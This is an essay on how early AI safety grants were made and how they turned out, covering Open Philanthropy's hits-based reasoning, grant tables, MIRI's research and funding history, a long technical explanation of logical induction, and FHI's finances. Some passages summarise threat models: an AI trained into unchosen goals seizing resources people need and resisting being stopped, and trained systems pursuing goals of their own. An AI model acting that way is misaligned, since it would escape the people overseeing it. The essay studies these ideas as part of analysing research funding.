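# Early AI safety grants and what they achieved: MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, CHAI, OpenAI, CSET and others

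## Who funded AI safety before 2020, and how such grants can be judged

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Its technical side focuses on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Its political side, AI governance, covers the laws, policies and institutions that steer the technology. Governments and large companies now pay for much of this work, but between 2000 and 2021 most of the money came from a few private donors, and hardly any established foundation was willing to fund it.

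### The field around 2015

In 2014 two small institutes did almost all the work on AI safety: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017) puts their combined spending on AI safety that year at $1.75 million. The whole field spent about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, by which time more than fifty organisations had some kind of AI safety programme, though most were tiny. MIRI, the largest research group, ended 2016 with seven research fellows, and Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had only just arrived.

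These figures are rough because they leave out computer scientists who worked on related problems for other reasons, and they assume a flat $300,000 a year for each researcher in industry. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* starts from the 2017 count, so its later estimates have the same weaknesses. Headcounts give a similar picture, though. According to *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, put the number of AI safety researchers at about 30 in 2017 and 100 in 2022, compared with more than 100,000 people working to make AI more capable.

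The first donors were rich individuals. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as key funders up to 2012; Thiel appears to have stopped after 2015. James Martin, a British writer on computing, endowed the Oxford school in which FHI opened in 2005. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run group in Boston, to pass on to researchers. Open Philanthropy surveyed the area that year and found no other large gift. The only old foundation among the main donors was the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation dating from 1925, which then put £10 million into a Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence.

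Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) became the largest early funder. Its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It funded part of the FLI programme in 2015 and made AI a priority the next year. By then Musk had turned to OpenAI, which was a nonprofit laboratory at the time. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, reported in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that it knew of no other private funder on a similar scale.

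Karnofsky's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Open Philanthropy, 2016) is the fullest record of why a careful funder initially stayed away from AI safety. He first heard the argument about AI risk in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities backed by strong evidence. He found the argument fascinating but did not act on it. MIRI had no impressive endorsements from people with relevant expertise. Many people he talked to thought its ideas were silly, and its staff seemed to think they might build a general AI themselves, well ahead of everyone else. Karnofsky inferred that the real experts had strong counterarguments but had not bothered to write them down.

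Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) tested that inference. Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it, but it drew wide and favourable attention. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was an alignment problem, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak. He concluded that the silence arose because the question fell outside every academic field. It mixed technical and social matters and did not fit into any branch of computer science.

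This is one funder's account, but any foundation that sent applications to expert reviewers would have faced the same obstacle, because nobody was in a position to vouch for the work. Karnofsky had also long suspected that AI methods would change so much before powerful AI arrived that early research would be useless. A lack of willing researchers was a smaller obstacle. When FLI offered Musk's money, it received more than 300 applications asking for nearly $100 million in total.

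### Hits-based giving and the 2016 forecast

Open Philanthropy entered the field with a policy of hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few large successes will make up for the failures. In an April 2016 essay, Holden Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy was open to supporting work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the expected value was high enough. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. A funder who accepts this approach cannot insist on strong evidence beforehand or defer to conventional wisdom, because the largest successes would seldom have passed those tests. Karnofsky's examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research,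 which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's support for the contraceptive pill.

He conceded that such a list might suffer from survivorship bias. The policy is also hard to check from outside, which is a worse problem. If the best grants tend to look ill-informed to most observers, an observer who thinks a grant is ill-informed has learned little about its quality. As a partial remedy, Karnofsky asked how much good each project could do if it fully succeeded and how much damage it could do if it was misguided. He investigated more where the damage could be great.

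For AI, the best case was enormous, but it was unclear whether it would come soon enough to matter. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. He defined this as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. One of his more detailed criteria was a system that could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at roughly human cost. He was moderately confident in the 10% figure and highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%.

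The evidence for the forecast was thin by ordinary standards. Karnofsky distrusted the available surveys because respondents seemed to answer off the cuff. He relied more on long conversations with three junior researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, whom he described as close friends and not a representative sample. (Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.) Still, the forecast strongly influenced the funding decision. Karnofsky wrote that the subject would have been a focus area even if the chance of transformative AI by 2036 were negligible, but with lower priority.

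The forecast also affected what he wanted to fund. Since nobody could say when such AI would come or what form it would take, he preferred spending that would be useful in many scenarios. He named increasing the number of technically trained people thinking about the risks as a main goal. This is field-building, and it favours academic centres, fellowships and general support (money the recipient can spend as it sees fit). In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen recalled that the forecast "felt very bold at the time" and counted it among early views that now look accurate or even conservative.

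### The grants and their size

The main early grants, in the order in which donors made them, were these. The sums leave out most renewals.

| Funder | Recipient | Year | Amount | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private donors, later including Thiel and Tallinn | MIRI | From 2000 | Many separate gifts | At first, to create a "friendly" self-improving AI; later, mathematical research on safe AI |
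| James Martin | FHI, Oxford | 2005 | Part of his gift for a new Oxford school | Study of large questions about humanity's future |
| Jaan Tallinn | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | 2012 | Seed money | Study and reduction of risks of human extinction |
| Elon Musk | FLI | 2015 | $10 million | Research on keeping AI beneficial |
| Open Philanthropy | FLI | 2015 | $1.2 million | More grants in the same programme |
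| Leverhulme Trust | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | 2015 | £10 million | Study of the opportunities and risks of AI |
| Open Philanthropy | Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Berkeley | 2016 | $5.6 million | To start an academic centre for alignment |
| Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | General support, with a seat on the board |
| Open Philanthropy | MIRI | 2017 | $3.75 million | General support |
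| Open Philanthropy | Established machine learning researchers | 2017–2021 | Separate grants, mostly of six or seven figures | Safety research in mainstream laboratories |
| Open Philanthropy | FHI, Oxford | 2018 | Up to £13.4 million | Research on global catastrophic risks, including AI |
| Open Philanthropy | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown | 2019 | $55 million over five years | Policy analysis on AI and security |

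The rows with a figure add up to roughly $140 million. Open Philanthropy gave about four-fifths of that, and its grants to OpenAI and CSET make up three-fifths of the total, so any overall judgement depends heavily on those two. They were also large relative to the rest of the field. In February 2017 AI Impacts published a forecast that the whole field would spend $10.5 million that year. A month later Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI almost as much per year for three years, though OpenAI spent most of its budget on building AI rather than on safety.

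These early grants were small by present standards. The main donors to AI safety gave about $550 million in 2025, of which about $400 million came from Coefficient Giving. Plans for 2026 come to nearly $1.8 billion, including about $1 billion from Coefficient Giving and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. These figures are estimates from public information, and they count some money twice because some funders give through others. At the 2025 rate, donors give as much every four or five days as the whole field spent in 2016, and Coefficient Giving alone gives as much as CSET's five-year grant in about seven weeks.

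### Five questions and three verdicts

Judging a grant means finding out how much it cost, what it was for, what the recipient produced, what would have happened without it, and what damage it might have done.

Cost and purpose are mostly on record, although a general-support grant has no purpose narrower than the recipient's own. Output is harder to judge. Papers are easy to count, but a field-building grant is meant to develop people, whose best work may come ten years later at another institution. The fourth question is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant. A donor who funds something that another donor was about to fund achieves little beyond saving the other donor's money. In 2016 few other donors were waiting to fund AI safety, but Karnofsky listed the possibility that well-funded AI laboratories would end up covering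 all the relevant research themselves. When several funders backed one recipient, the credit also has to be divided among them, and one way to do this is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory.

Karnofsky acknowledged in 2016 that it "would be easy to do harm while trying to do good". He feared that talk of AI risk would feed exaggerated press coverage and bring on premature regulation, and that research begun without the support of leading AI scientists would make the subject less respectable. He did not list among his major reservations the danger that safety money might speed up the building of advanced AI. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy addressed the question openly in 2020, in a passage that Berger and Oehlsen quote. He wrote that he did not know whether accelerating AI would raise or lower the odds of a good outcome, or whether tighter regulation would reduce catastrophic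 risk. Given that uncertainty, Open Philanthropy could not be sure whether its own grants were helping or doing harm.

The answers lead to one of three verdicts. A grant is a hit if it brought a clear benefit that was large for its cost, a miss if it brought little benefit for its cost, and a harm if it probably made the world worse.

All three describe results, and results are an unreliable guide to how well the funder chose. If the risky $1 million grant in the earlier example instead had a 10% chance of preventing 6,000 deaths, its expected value would be 600 deaths prevented, against 500 for the safe grant. A donor who wants to save the most lives should then choose the risky grant, even though it will fail nine times in ten. Ten independent grants at these odds would all fail about 35% of the time (0.9^10). With only a dozen or so early AI safety grants to look at, a poor record or a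 single great success would be weak evidence about the funder's judgement.

### The evidence, and what is missing

Open Philanthropy published write-ups of its grants, which give the amount, the purpose and some of the reasoning. They are less candid than they look, partly because of how they were produced. Staff argued for a grant in an internal document, which other staff turned into a public page only after decision-makers had approved the basic idea. Open Philanthropy chose this procedure so that the need to justify a grant in public would not distort the decision. In August 2017 it also stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it works with, which matters because funders and recipients in this field were often friends.

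Recipients' annual reports list papers, staff and events, but the people who write them have an incentive to present them well. The funder's yearly reviews of itself used different measures. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* gives the main goal for the year as increasing the level of grantmaking, which a funder can fully meet even if none of its grants achieve anything.

Outsiders working in their spare time produced better assessments. Every year from 2016 to 2021, a writer using the name Larks published a comparison of AI safety organisations, having read much of their research and compared it with their budgets and cash reserves. No other outside source covers the period so fully. But Larks was advising donors on where to give next, not judging whether earlier money had been well spent, and a year's research output is a poor measure of influence on policy or on people's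 careers. In the last edition, Larks told readers to assume a conflict of interest with any organisation under review, because there were so many conflicts and some were confidential.

*Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (Sempere, 2021) tried to quantify the impact of groups concerned with the long-term future, but did not produce estimates that could be used to rank them, because too many uncertainties remained and the groups' achievements had no common unit. Sempere also mostly skipped the organisations that Larks covered, so the more quantitative method was hardly applied to the main recipients of early AI safety money. Sempere was unusually open about error rates, reporting two significant mistakes in an earlier review of 24 small grants.

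Some people have called for more systematic evaluation. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, offered $1,500 to anyone who would study that question. Eevee (2023), in *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, still wanted an equivalent of GiveWell. Larks replied that the yearly reviews had become a huge and somewhat painful amount of work, with little sign of how many people they helped. The later *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* maps the research, but directing donations is not its main aim.

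No funder has published a formal evaluation of its early AI safety grants, with a stated method, access to internal records and a judgement on each. Coefficient Giving's staff forecast the odds that a grant will succeed and track the results, but they have not published a grant-by-grant record of those forecasts for AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* gives examples of successes and disappointments from protein design, housing, farm animal welfare, malaria and pandemic policy, but none from AI safety. There is even less evidence on what would have happened without the money, because almost nobody recorded at the time which other donors a recipient had approached, or what it would have cut if Open Philanthropy had declined.

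## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, funded from 2000

MIRI was the oldest of Open Philanthropy's grantees in this field and the one it came closest to evaluating formally. Open Philanthropy sent MIRI's papers to outside experts before making a first grant in 2016. By then Holden Karnofsky had been arguing with MIRI's supporters for years. On the GiveWell blog (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and deserved serious discussion, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor. He explained his reasons at length in 2012.

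### The 2012 critique

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. For years its staff mainly wrote for the public, sought out influential thinkers and co-hosted an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky summarised the institute's case for support roughly as follows. A machine far more intelligent than people will probably maximise some utility function, which gives a score to every possible outcome. Almost any such function would lead the machine to destroy what people value. Somebody must therefore work out beforehand what a "friendly" function would look like.

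Karnofsky thought this plan was itself dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute switched on its machine, even after 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked a formal argument for its safety. He argued that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way, and that by the institute's own reasoning a small error in the function would be fatal.

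Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool. A tool calculates which action would score best by some measure, then displays it and leaves the decision to a person. An agent makes the same calculation but carries out the action itself. Google Maps is a tool because it ranks the routes and the driver picks one. Karnofsky argued that nearly all software worked this way and that a general AI could too. Such a tool might even help people solve the safety problem, which would make earlier work on friendliness redundant.

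His remaining complaints were about the organisation, where he saw habits he associated with ineffective charities and no particular evidence that the staff were suited to their task. Like the institute's leading figures, he rejected a common argument among supporters that even a tiny chance of success would justify a gift because so much was at stake. He concluded that, given the institute's finances at the time, withholding money would probably serve its mission better than donating. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director and later an employee of Open Philanthropy, read a draft and replied that the complaints were generally either correct or not yet answered in clear writing.

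A few rich donors had already decided for themselves to support MIRI. MIRI's *Top Contributors* list, last updated in April 2026, credits the Thiel Foundation and Jaan Tallinn with about $1.6 million each over the years. Tallinn's share is larger than that, because two grantmakers that have distributed much of his money, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave another $4.5 million. In an exchange with Karnofsky that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn praised the Summit as a place to spread ideas. He wanted research to produce more practical things, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly.

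Karnofsky changed his mind about AI risk in general after the reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In his account for Open Philanthropy, he also revisited his specific objections to MIRI. He had guessed that AI experts were silent because they had something like his tool argument in mind, but when they responded to Bostrom, none of them used it. He also learned more about deep learning, which trains large networks on data, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions. These methods seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and they made it hard to see how a system reached its answers. MIRI had meanwhile improved as an organisation. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits Muehlhauser with making it more professional, and under him it sold the Summit and turned to mathematical research.

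By 2016 Karnofsky knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. That was a reason to take them seriously, but it did not show whether their mathematics was good.

### The 2016 review of MIRI's papers

MIRI's main research programme, which it called agent foundations, was a mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its five best results from the previous eighteen months, with some preference for work by newer staff. Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers shared the internal reviews. Karnofsky had relied on three of them, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, for his forecast. The fourth, Paul Christiano, had thought about these questions the longest. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student were the external reviewers. Daniel Dewey of Open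 Philanthropy separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the programme.

External reviewers judged whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and how much they added to the understanding of reasoning. The advisers had to say how far the results advanced MIRI's own programme, and whether more work of this kind would reduce the risks from AI. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the reports on the three finished papers.

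The best-received paper was by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who asked how a program could check proofs about programs much like itself, as software might do before installing its own next version. Kurt Gödel had shown that a rich enough logical system cannot prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar worked around this limit with a tower of assumptions in which each layer can be used to justify the one beneath, and implemented it in proof-checking software. The external reviewer knew of no earlier general-purpose system that allowed a tower of any height, and guessed that about twenty people in the world could start such a project immediately. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried it on any real self-updating program. Both advisers doubted that the problem would ever matter, because they expected practical AI to rely on rules of thumb rather than proofs.

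The other two papers got worse reviews. In "Inductive Coherence", Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues gave a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. One reviewer objected that the running time was doubly exponential, and that a user who stopped early would probably be unable to tell how close the current estimate was to the final one. "Asymptotic Convergence" was about predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish. One external reviewer found mistakes in its proofs, though they were probably repairable. Another thought that a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two.

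Open Philanthropy compared the whole output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers also agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within twenty years through deep learning. AI has since advanced through deep learning, so their concern now looks well founded.

Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director, replied for MIRI in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). Before any reviews came back, he had sent Open Philanthropy forecasts giving the three papers between an 8% and a 20% chance of a "good" verdict from an external reviewer. He correctly predicted that most readers would be unimpressed, but he had also expected no serious technical flaws. MIRI later issued a correction to "Asymptotic Convergence".

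Soares mainly argued that the reviewers had judged the papers as attempts at useful algorithms, whereas MIRI wanted a theory of how good reasoning works. He accepted that the first very powerful AI systems would probably be built without such a theory. He disagreed with the advisers about how hard it would be to align those systems without one, and about whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first. Reviewing individual papers could not have settled either disagreement, because neither was about the quality of the mathematics.

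Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers. Its staff thought they could have defended any annual figure from zero to $1.5 million, and they mistrusted their own assessment because hardly anyone was qualified to make it. They thought MIRI would bring more technical people into the field without drawing them away from better jobs, and that its unusual pessimism was worth having in the debate. They also wanted to recognise MIRI's in-depth writing about the alignment problem since 2001. A smaller part of the grant compensated MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

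They also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid of being associated with it.

### Logical induction

The fifth result was still secret during the review, and only Christiano and Dewey assessed it. Garrabrant and four co-authors released it in September 2016 as "Logical Induction", which addresses how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

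Ordinary probability theory cannot represent uncertainty about a mathematical fact that nobody has worked out. One of the external reviewers gave the example of the decimal digit of pi at position 10^100. Mathematics fixes that digit, so under the standard rules the probability that it is a 7 must be either 0 or 1. Yet nobody can calculate the digit, and a sensible person would put the probability at one in ten. The standard rules in effect assume a reasoner who has already worked out every consequence of what it knows.

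Garrabrant and his colleagues replaced that reasoner with a market, which works as follows.

1. **Prices.** For every mathematical claim there is a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The market sets a price between $0 and $1 each day, and that price is the probability of the claim. Meanwhile a separate program proves theorems one after another and so gradually settles claims.

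2. **Traders.** A trader is a program that reads the prices so far and places orders. An efficient trader is one that can work out its orders for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Each trader can be thought of as betting on one pattern, for example that sevens are rarer than their price implies. Its orders must change smoothly as prices change.

3. **The criterion.** A "world" is any way of marking claims true or false that does not contradict the theorems proved so far by the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". Let V(n, w) be the value of a trader's cash and shares on day n in world w. The trader exploits the market if V(n, w) never falls below some fixed floor, whatever n and w are, yet has no ceiling. In other words, the trader can win without limit while risking only a limited loss. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader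 exploits them.

4. **The algorithm.** Against any single trader, the market can find prices at which that day's orders cannot make money in any world, apart from a negligible error. At those prices the trader buys only what already costs $1, sells only what already costs nothing, or stays out. Smooth orders guarantee that such prices exist. The algorithm gives every efficient trader a limited budget, merges them into one weighted super-trader, adding another trader to the calculation each day, and sets prices against that. If any one of them could win without limit, the super-trader would too, and the prices rule that out.

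Suppose the market charges 20 cents for each claim of the form "this digit of pi is a 7", for a long series of digits in which one in ten is a 7. A trader sells one share, waits until the theorem-prover has settled the claim, then sells the next. Ten sales bring in $2 and cost $1 in payouts on average, so the trader makes about $1 on every ten shares and $100 on every thousand. An early run of sevens would cause a limited loss, with at most 80 cents at risk on the unsettled share, but the gains have no limit. This trader exploits the market, so the price cannot stay at 20 cents. It cannot stay at 5 cents either, because a buyer would then pay 50 cents for ten shares and collect about $1. The price has to settle near 10 cents, unless some efficient program can predict the digits better than that.

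Trading also enforces logical consistency. Each digit must be one of the ten from 0 to 9. If the market priced each of the ten possible claims about a digit's value at 11 cents, a trader could sell one share in each for a total of $1.10 and pay out exactly $1. The trader could repeat this with every new digit, so in the long run the ten prices must add up to $1.

This explains why MIRI had cared about two papers that bored the reviewers. The market does two things that the papers had handled separately. As Soares described it, "Inductive Coherence" gave a way to respect logical relations between claims, and "Asymptotic Convergence" gave a way to learn from observed frequencies, but the simple methods for the two tasks conflicted.

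The result also helped MIRI win a grant from Open Philanthropy in October 2017, worth $3.75 million over three years and intended to cover about half its budget. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) gives as the main reason a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher. It does not name the reviewer, but describes them as interested in AI safety and generally regarded as outstanding in the machine learning community. A lesser reason was that Open Philanthropy had by then made several other AI safety grants, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. Most of its advisers remained unconvinced, and it was still sceptical of MIRI's research overall, but it now saw a much more robust case that the work had a small but real chance of being extremely valuable.

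Hits-based giving allows a funder to act on one expert's enthusiasm when many others have doubts. But this expert was judging the quality of an idea, while the advisers mainly doubted that such ideas would ever bear on real AI systems. Nine years later, their doubt looks justified. Logical induction has no known use in building, testing or monitoring AI. The algorithm is far too slow to run on anything of practical size, and its guarantees mostly describe the long run, not how good the prices are on a particular day. It has had some influence within theory. For example, in 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer took a related approach to how an agent with limited computing power should choose between options.

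### Private research and larger gifts, 2017 to 2021

By the time that grant arrived, MIRI had moved much of its effort to a new research programme, begun early in 2017, which needed software engineers as well as mathematicians. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Soares described the aim as "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without continually running into contradictions. He also announced that MIRI would keep new results private by default, partly for fear that they would help others build powerful AI sooner. MIRI wanted to add ten research staff in 2018 and 2019, but by late 2018 it had added only two.

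Secrecy removed the main means by which a funder could check the work, yet the grants grew. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists $2.65 million for MIRI in 2019. In April 2020 MIRI (2020) announced another $7.7 million, its largest grant up to then. Together with the rest of the 2019 money, this would cover about 60% of its budget for two years. (Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was to have provided $1.46 million of the sum, but Open Philanthropy dropped the partnership and other funders replaced him.)

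Open Philanthropy let a committee set the amounts of these two grants by pooling its members' judgements, and said its view of the pros and cons had not changed much. It published a brief notice for a grant fifteen times as large as the $500,000 grant of 2016, which it had explained in several thousand words.

In December 2020 MIRI (2020) reported that the programme it began in 2017 had "at this point, largely failed". Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the programme to keep it as their main effort. MIRI continued some of its older mathematical work and still published new papers on it.

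Five months later, two cryptocurrency investors gave MIRI about $20 million. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) describes an anonymous gift of digital tokens, which MIRI sold for $15.6 million. The donor limited MIRI to spending $2.5 million of this a year from 2021 to 2024, with the rest available in 2025. Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, unexpectedly gave another $4.4 million. Open Philanthropy's four grants and the main gifts from individuals since 2021 were:

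| Year | Donor | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 | One year |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $3.75 million | Three years |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $2.65 million | Two years |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $7.7 million | Two years |
| 2021 | Anonymous cryptocurrency investor | $15.6 million | Released in stages to 2025 |
| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | $4.4 million | None announced |
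| 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | $10 million | None announced |
| 2026 | Anonymous Ethereum investor | $2.9 million | None announced |

Between April 2020 and May 2021, donors promised or gave MIRI nearly $28 million, about four times what it had expected to spend in 2020. The money arrived just as MIRI's leaders lost faith in the research that most of it was meant to support. Because nearly all of it was general support, MIRI could keep it while they looked for something else to work on.

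### From research to public argument

MIRI's search for a new strategy took about three years. MIRI (2024) explained that it had held no fundraiser since 2019 because it received large gifts in 2020 and 2021 and had scaled back its alignment research during the search. Early in 2024 it named policy, communications and research as its priorities, and expected research to rank below the other two. Its leaders had come to doubt that anyone would solve alignment in time, so they aimed to persuade governments to stop people from building machines more intelligent than humans. MIRI hired writers and set up a team to study how governments could enforce such a halt.

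In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that current training methods give an AI goals that nobody chose and nobody can reliably inspect. A superintelligent system with such goals would have reasons to take control of resources that people need to live, and people could not stop it. They call for an international ban on building superintelligent AI.

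The book became a New York Times bestseller, and its endorsers included Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. The Guardian reviewed it favourably, while Stephen Marche in the New York Times and Adam Becker in the Atlantic were scathing. William MacAskill, a philosopher who shares the general worry about AI, objected that the argument depends too much on an analogy with biological evolution and on a sudden jump from weak to overwhelming AI. If progress is gradual, developers may be able to find and correct bad goals in weaker systems first.

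MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years that December. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), it raised $3.4 million, including matching funds, against a target of $6 million. Of roughly 350 donors, 195 were new. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to close the gap, and Moskovitz gave $10 million. MIRI estimated that the fundraiser and these gifts had roughly tripled its reserves. In late 2026 it had enough money for several years. By then it was no longer chiefly a research institute and was committed to a ban that no government has adopted.

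### Failed research or successful advocacy

MIRI's largest donors have given it about $58 million over its history, and there are two common accounts of what the money bought.

On one account, MIRI failed as a research institute. The best evidence is that its own leaders said their main project had not worked, which few organisations admit. The 2016 reviewers had also predicted that agent foundations would be of little use for deep learning. MIRI has published little of what its private programme found, so other researchers can hardly learn even from its mistakes.

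However, the 2020 admission covered only the programme begun in 2017, not everything MIRI had studied. It is also weak evidence that funding MIRI was a mistake, since Soares and Yudkowsky had always held that alignment was extremely difficult. That helps justify the decision to fund the work, but it does not show that the work succeeded.

On the other account, MIRI mainly spread an idea and found people to work on it, rather than producing mathematics. Its effect on Karnofsky is the clearest example. The people who introduced him to the alignment problem pointed him to Yudkowsky and MIRI in particular, and when he skimmed *Superintelligence* before its release, he thought its message was very similar to what MIRI had long argued. Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with inspiring or supporting other useful researchers, and with early funding for two training organisations. In 2019 Evan Hubinger,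 then at MIRI, and four co-authors published *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which gave researchers a vocabulary for the danger that a trained system might pursue goals of its own. Hubinger later moved to Anthropic to work on such problems.

This account is harder to test, because others might have spread the idea without MIRI. Bostrom had been writing about the dangers of machine intelligence since at least 2003, and his book persuaded AI researchers to discuss the subject after a decade of MIRI's essays had not. Open Philanthropy thought MIRI had put some researchers off. Some of the attention was also bad from MIRI's standpoint, because DeepMind's founders met Thiel, their first major investor, through MIRI's Summit.

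Both accounts understate how much the timing of the gifts matters. The early gifts have the best claim to be a hit, because most of MIRI's influence on Karnofsky, Bostrom's readers and the first generation of researchers came before 2016, when it operated on $2 million a year or less from Thiel, Tallinn and many smaller donors. If MIRI advanced the discussion of AI risk by even a year or two, those gifts were a bargain.

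Open Philanthropy's four grants mainly paid for the later research and, on the public evidence, were unsuccessful. Logical induction was already finished when the largest grant arrived, and the private programme produced little that anyone else could use. The counterfactual impact of the 2020 grant was probably even smaller. Without it, MIRI would have had to cut back for a year, but the 2021 gifts would then have more than replaced the money. Those gifts helped to keep MIRI going until it wrote the book and built its policy team. Their value now depends on whether the book and the policy work change what governments or AI companies do, which book sales don't measure.

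## Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 to 2024

The Future of Humanity Institute made arguments about AI similar to MIRI's, but from inside Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. MIRI worked outside the universities, and for years few academics took it seriously. Oxford's name brought the institute readers, recruits and grants, but the faculty also controlled its hiring, and in 2024 the university closed it.

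Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study questions about humanity's distant future that no academic discipline covered. Its central subject was existential risk, the danger that humanity will die out or permanently lose the chance of a good future. At first its staff wrote mostly about the ethics of enhancing human abilities. AI became a main subject only around 2011.

### Who paid for it

The fullest account of FHI's finances is in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist who worked at the institute from 2006 until it closed, wrote the report.

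James Martin's school gave FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, a small part of the more than £70 million that Martin gave Oxford. The journalist Tom Ough (2025) recounts in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that Bostrom heard about Martin's plans from another young philosopher and made his case to the university's fundraising office. A research council would probably have turned him down, because academic funders favour subjects with prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home. Sandberg concedes that FHI began with none of these.

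In its first years FHI had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom, and they often had to study what funders would pay for. From 2006 to 2008 the European Union paid them to study the ethics of cognitive enhancement. Between 2013 and 2016 the insurer Amlin gave £0.9 million for research on whether insurers' reliance on the same imperfect catastrophe models could endanger the whole industry. Sandberg admits that staff sometimes did less relevant research to pay the bills.

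Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought in larger sums. In 2015 FHI researchers won $1.8 million from the FLI programme that Musk financed, and the European Research Council awarded €2 million for a project on making decisions under deep uncertainty. By early 2017 FHI was spending about £1 million a year, mostly from academic grants that were hard to predict.

Open Philanthropy then gave FHI £1.62 million in general support. Of this, £1 million was for reserves, so that FHI could offer people jobs before it knew whether its next grant would come through. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) justifies the grant largely by pointing to Bostrom. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, considered Bostrom's book the best strategic analysis of AI risk to date. The write-up also contains a good argument against giving much more. A large part of FHI's best work came from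 Bostrom, his own work already had funding, and he gave junior researchers little guidance, so extra money would probably bring diminishing returns. Beckstead had worked at FHI in 2013 and 2014, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, but the write-up does not mention this.

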